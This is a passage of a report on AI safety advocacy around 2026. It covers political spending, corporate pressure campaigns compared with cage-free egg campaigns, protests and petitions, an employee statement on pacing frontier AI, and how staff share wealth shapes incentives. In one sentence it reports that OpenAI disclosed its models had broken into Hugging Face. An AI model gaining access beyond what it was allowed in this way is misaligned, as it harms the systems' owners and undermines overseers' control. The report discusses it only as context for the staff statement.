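The spending may still matter when Congress votes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so his side needs only a minority to block a bill. The 60-vote threshold also helps safety advocates when they try to block a bill, as they are doing with federal preemption of state laws.

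Relying on Public First also has a drawback for advocates, because the frontier developer Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund it. Anthropic has supported laws it could easily comply with, and a network that depends on its money might hesitate to demand a law that would stop it from releasing a model. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group formed to counter Leading the Future, gets some of its money from OpenAI researchers instead. It had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), and was aiming for $15 million. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates, Democrat Jimmy Gomez and Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost.

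### Campaigns against named companies

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, tries to change companies' behaviour by publicising it. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy, where such campaigns have been unusually successful. The share of farmed hens living outside cages had risen only from 3% to 5% by about 2015, then reached 36% within a decade. Many advocates credit campaigns that persuaded restaurants, supermarkets and caterers to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

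In these campaigns, campaigners usually approached a company privately first. If it refused to change, they threatened to show its customers how the hens lived. Persuading a dozen executives was much easier than persuading ten million shoppers, and each company that agreed made it harder for the next to refuse. Campaigners also started with small targets, getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras years before they won a promise on eggs from McDonald's.

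Campaigners could also check their progress. The Humane League, one of the main groups, calculated how much of the industry its agreements covered and followed monthly government figures on caged birds, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League*. Campaigners needed to check because companies can break promises. *Articles by PJ Nyman* describes protests in ten Canadian cities against the supermarket chain Sobeys, which was weeks away from missing a cage-free deadline it had accepted ten years earlier.

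The Midas Project copied the habit of starting small, and first targeted Cognition, a start-up that sells an AI coding agent. Johnston considered it risky, behind on safety and too small to ignore a campaign. Other advocates objected that Cognition built its product on other companies' models, so a change there would do little about the most dangerous systems. They also doubted that AI companies care as much about public image as food companies do, and suggested that campaigners might get further by talking to employees, regulators and investors. Johnston answered that animal campaigners had done very well against caterers, which sell to hospitals and universities rather than to the public, because a university that worries about its students' opinions can cancel a contract worth millions.

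The comparison is weakest when advocates want a company to slow down. A restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs pays a bit more and perhaps raises its prices, but it sells the same breakfast and doesn't risk losing its whole business to a rival that keeps buying caged eggs. A frontier developer that agrees to train less powerful models is giving up its main product, and its rivals could take its customers and staff within months. Advocates and developers also couldn't agree on a deadline ten years away, like the one Sobeys agreed to, if the danger might arrive in two.

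The comparison works better for demands that are relatively easy for a developer to meet and that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety framework or giving evaluators more access. The Midas Project could also campaign for a company to keep its existing promises. That work became more valuable in January 2026, when SB 53 made it illegal in California for a large developer to break its own safety framework. A watchdog that spots a violation can now report it to the attorney general as well as to the press.

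Johnston also asked supporters to write to the attorneys general reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. He had found almost no earlier examples of the public doing this, so he thought a few polite letters might stand out. He didn't expect to block the conversion, but thought scrutiny might significantly change "the value and nature of the eventual deal". The deal did change, though it is hard to tell how much the letters contributed.

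### Protest

Other advocates wanted to apply more public pressure than watchdogs and letter-writers could. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI and doesn't let its members break the law. Stop AI, a smaller group, opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London, told Transformer that a one-day protest wouldn't put enough pressure on a company, and that protesters had to be "actually annoying" and keep coming back.

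The protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks this is partly because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The hunger strikes got press attention, but there is no evidence that they changed what any company built.

Petitions have attracted far more people. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, later collected more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and developers have continued to work towards superintelligence.

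Some safety advocates think a mass movement would do harm. The writer Anton Leicht expects it to muddle the policy debate with unworkable proposals and make sensible organisations look like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that safety experts would be outnumbered by passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem. He cites arguments over data centres' water use as an example. A threat of violence by one activist could also damage the others. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

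Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is less worried. Her organisation found that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular but drew so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups won policy changes. She thinks AI groups would need to agree on a common goal first, as the climate movement did.

The fight over data centres supports both sides. Campaigners have won real restrictions, with 43 cities voting to limit construction by Election Day. That is more than PauseAI has achieved, and developers need data centres to train larger models. But many of the residents who voted for limits were probably thinking about electricity bills and noise. A developer could satisfy them by building elsewhere, without reducing the danger from its models.

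Mass movements also tend to be slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery.

### Back towards the companies

A few people have moved in the other direction since 2023, from legislation to appealing directly to companies. In September 2026, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws wrote to AI developers, urging them to work together on slowing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They doubted that legislation would arrive in time, and their letter described such joint efforts as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

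Paul Christiano, a safety expert, went further and joined the board of OpenAI's charity that same month. Safety experts in similar positions failed in 2023, but the charity's safety committee can now stop a single release without dismissing anyone.

Safety advocates have put much less effort into investor campaigns and seem to have left shareholder proposals on AI to other groups. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the best-known safety-minded investors, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This removed a conflict of interest but was not an attempt to influence the company.

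Moskovitz and Tuna also founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $8 billion to global health, AI safety and other causes since 2014. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might "grow a lot" because it wanted to spend faster, but he didn't explain how it would choose between boards, laws and investors.

### Could staff become allies?

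Employees have become more willing to speak out about safety since OpenAI's staff forced its board to take Altman back. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for the right to criticise their companies over risks. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", The Hill reported. In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

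A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

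The signers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them want the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause now. The third party could check that every company was slowing down. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned another reason to involve the government, which is that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law.

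OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI added that AI might one day advance so fast "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Their support makes the statement easier to act on, but also less of a challenge to the companies, since any of their employees who signed it were agreeing with their employer.

Support also varied a lot. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that compares signatures with the number of staff each company has on LinkedIn:

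| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

In November 2023, about nine in ten of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. The 2026 signers were a small minority and made no threats, though their seniority makes up for some of this. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that almost a quarter of those who signed by the end of the first day did so anonymously, so some may have feared trouble at work even over a statement that their leaders supported.

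Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He argued that engineers who believed a bridge might well collapse would close it immediately rather than begin by promising better commutes. Zvi agreed that some of the wording was too soft but thought stronger language would have drawn fewer signatures.

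The government has not yet built what the employees asked for, and September's White House accord covers only controls inside each company.

OpenAI's staff won something more concrete. After the Bores primary, they objected to donations by Brockman, the company's president, to the super PAC Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute from internal messages. Staff warned that it was hurting the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, which is known for being stricter on safety, according to *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى أنثروبيك* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026). Brockman told colleagues that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more.

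The staff were using the same threat to leave that had defeated the board in 2023, but this time it favoured regulation, because the obvious place to go was no longer Microsoft but a competitor that campaigned for AI laws. Companies therefore have some reason to listen to safety-minded staff as long as a rival with a better reputation wants to hire them. The victory was still limited, since Brockman had already given the first $25 million and giving up a personal donation cost OpenAI nothing. Staff who oppose a profitable release would be asking for much more, and OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October shows that employees can lose such arguments.

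### What share wealth may change

Employees also have far more to lose than they did in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, although individual holdings must vary enormously. If a safety delay cut the share price by 5%, employees would lose an average of about $2.2 million each. That gives them a strong reason to accept the company's view that a model is ready.

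The pressure may ease after spring 2027. Until then, many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares, KSL reports. Once they have sold, a fall in the share price will hurt them less and they can more easily afford to resign in protest, so advocates may find it easier to win staff support in a fight with management.

Some of the money could also pay for advocacy. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, according to an analysis cited by the Center for Political Accountability. Richer employees could give far more. Anthropic's founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic describes this pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

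A founder who intends to give away a billion dollars' worth of shares still has a conflict of interest, because keeping the share price high leaves more for the cause. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of stock with its own shares, so a charity that keeps those shares becomes a part-owner of the company. A safety group funded this way would lose money if it persuaded regulators to delay Anthropic's next model, unless it sold the shares first.

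Not all of the new money will be available for politics. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, but the fund won't support lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Groups that campaign for stricter laws will have to ask founders and employees for personal donations, and will compete for them with charities that fight malaria and extreme poverty.
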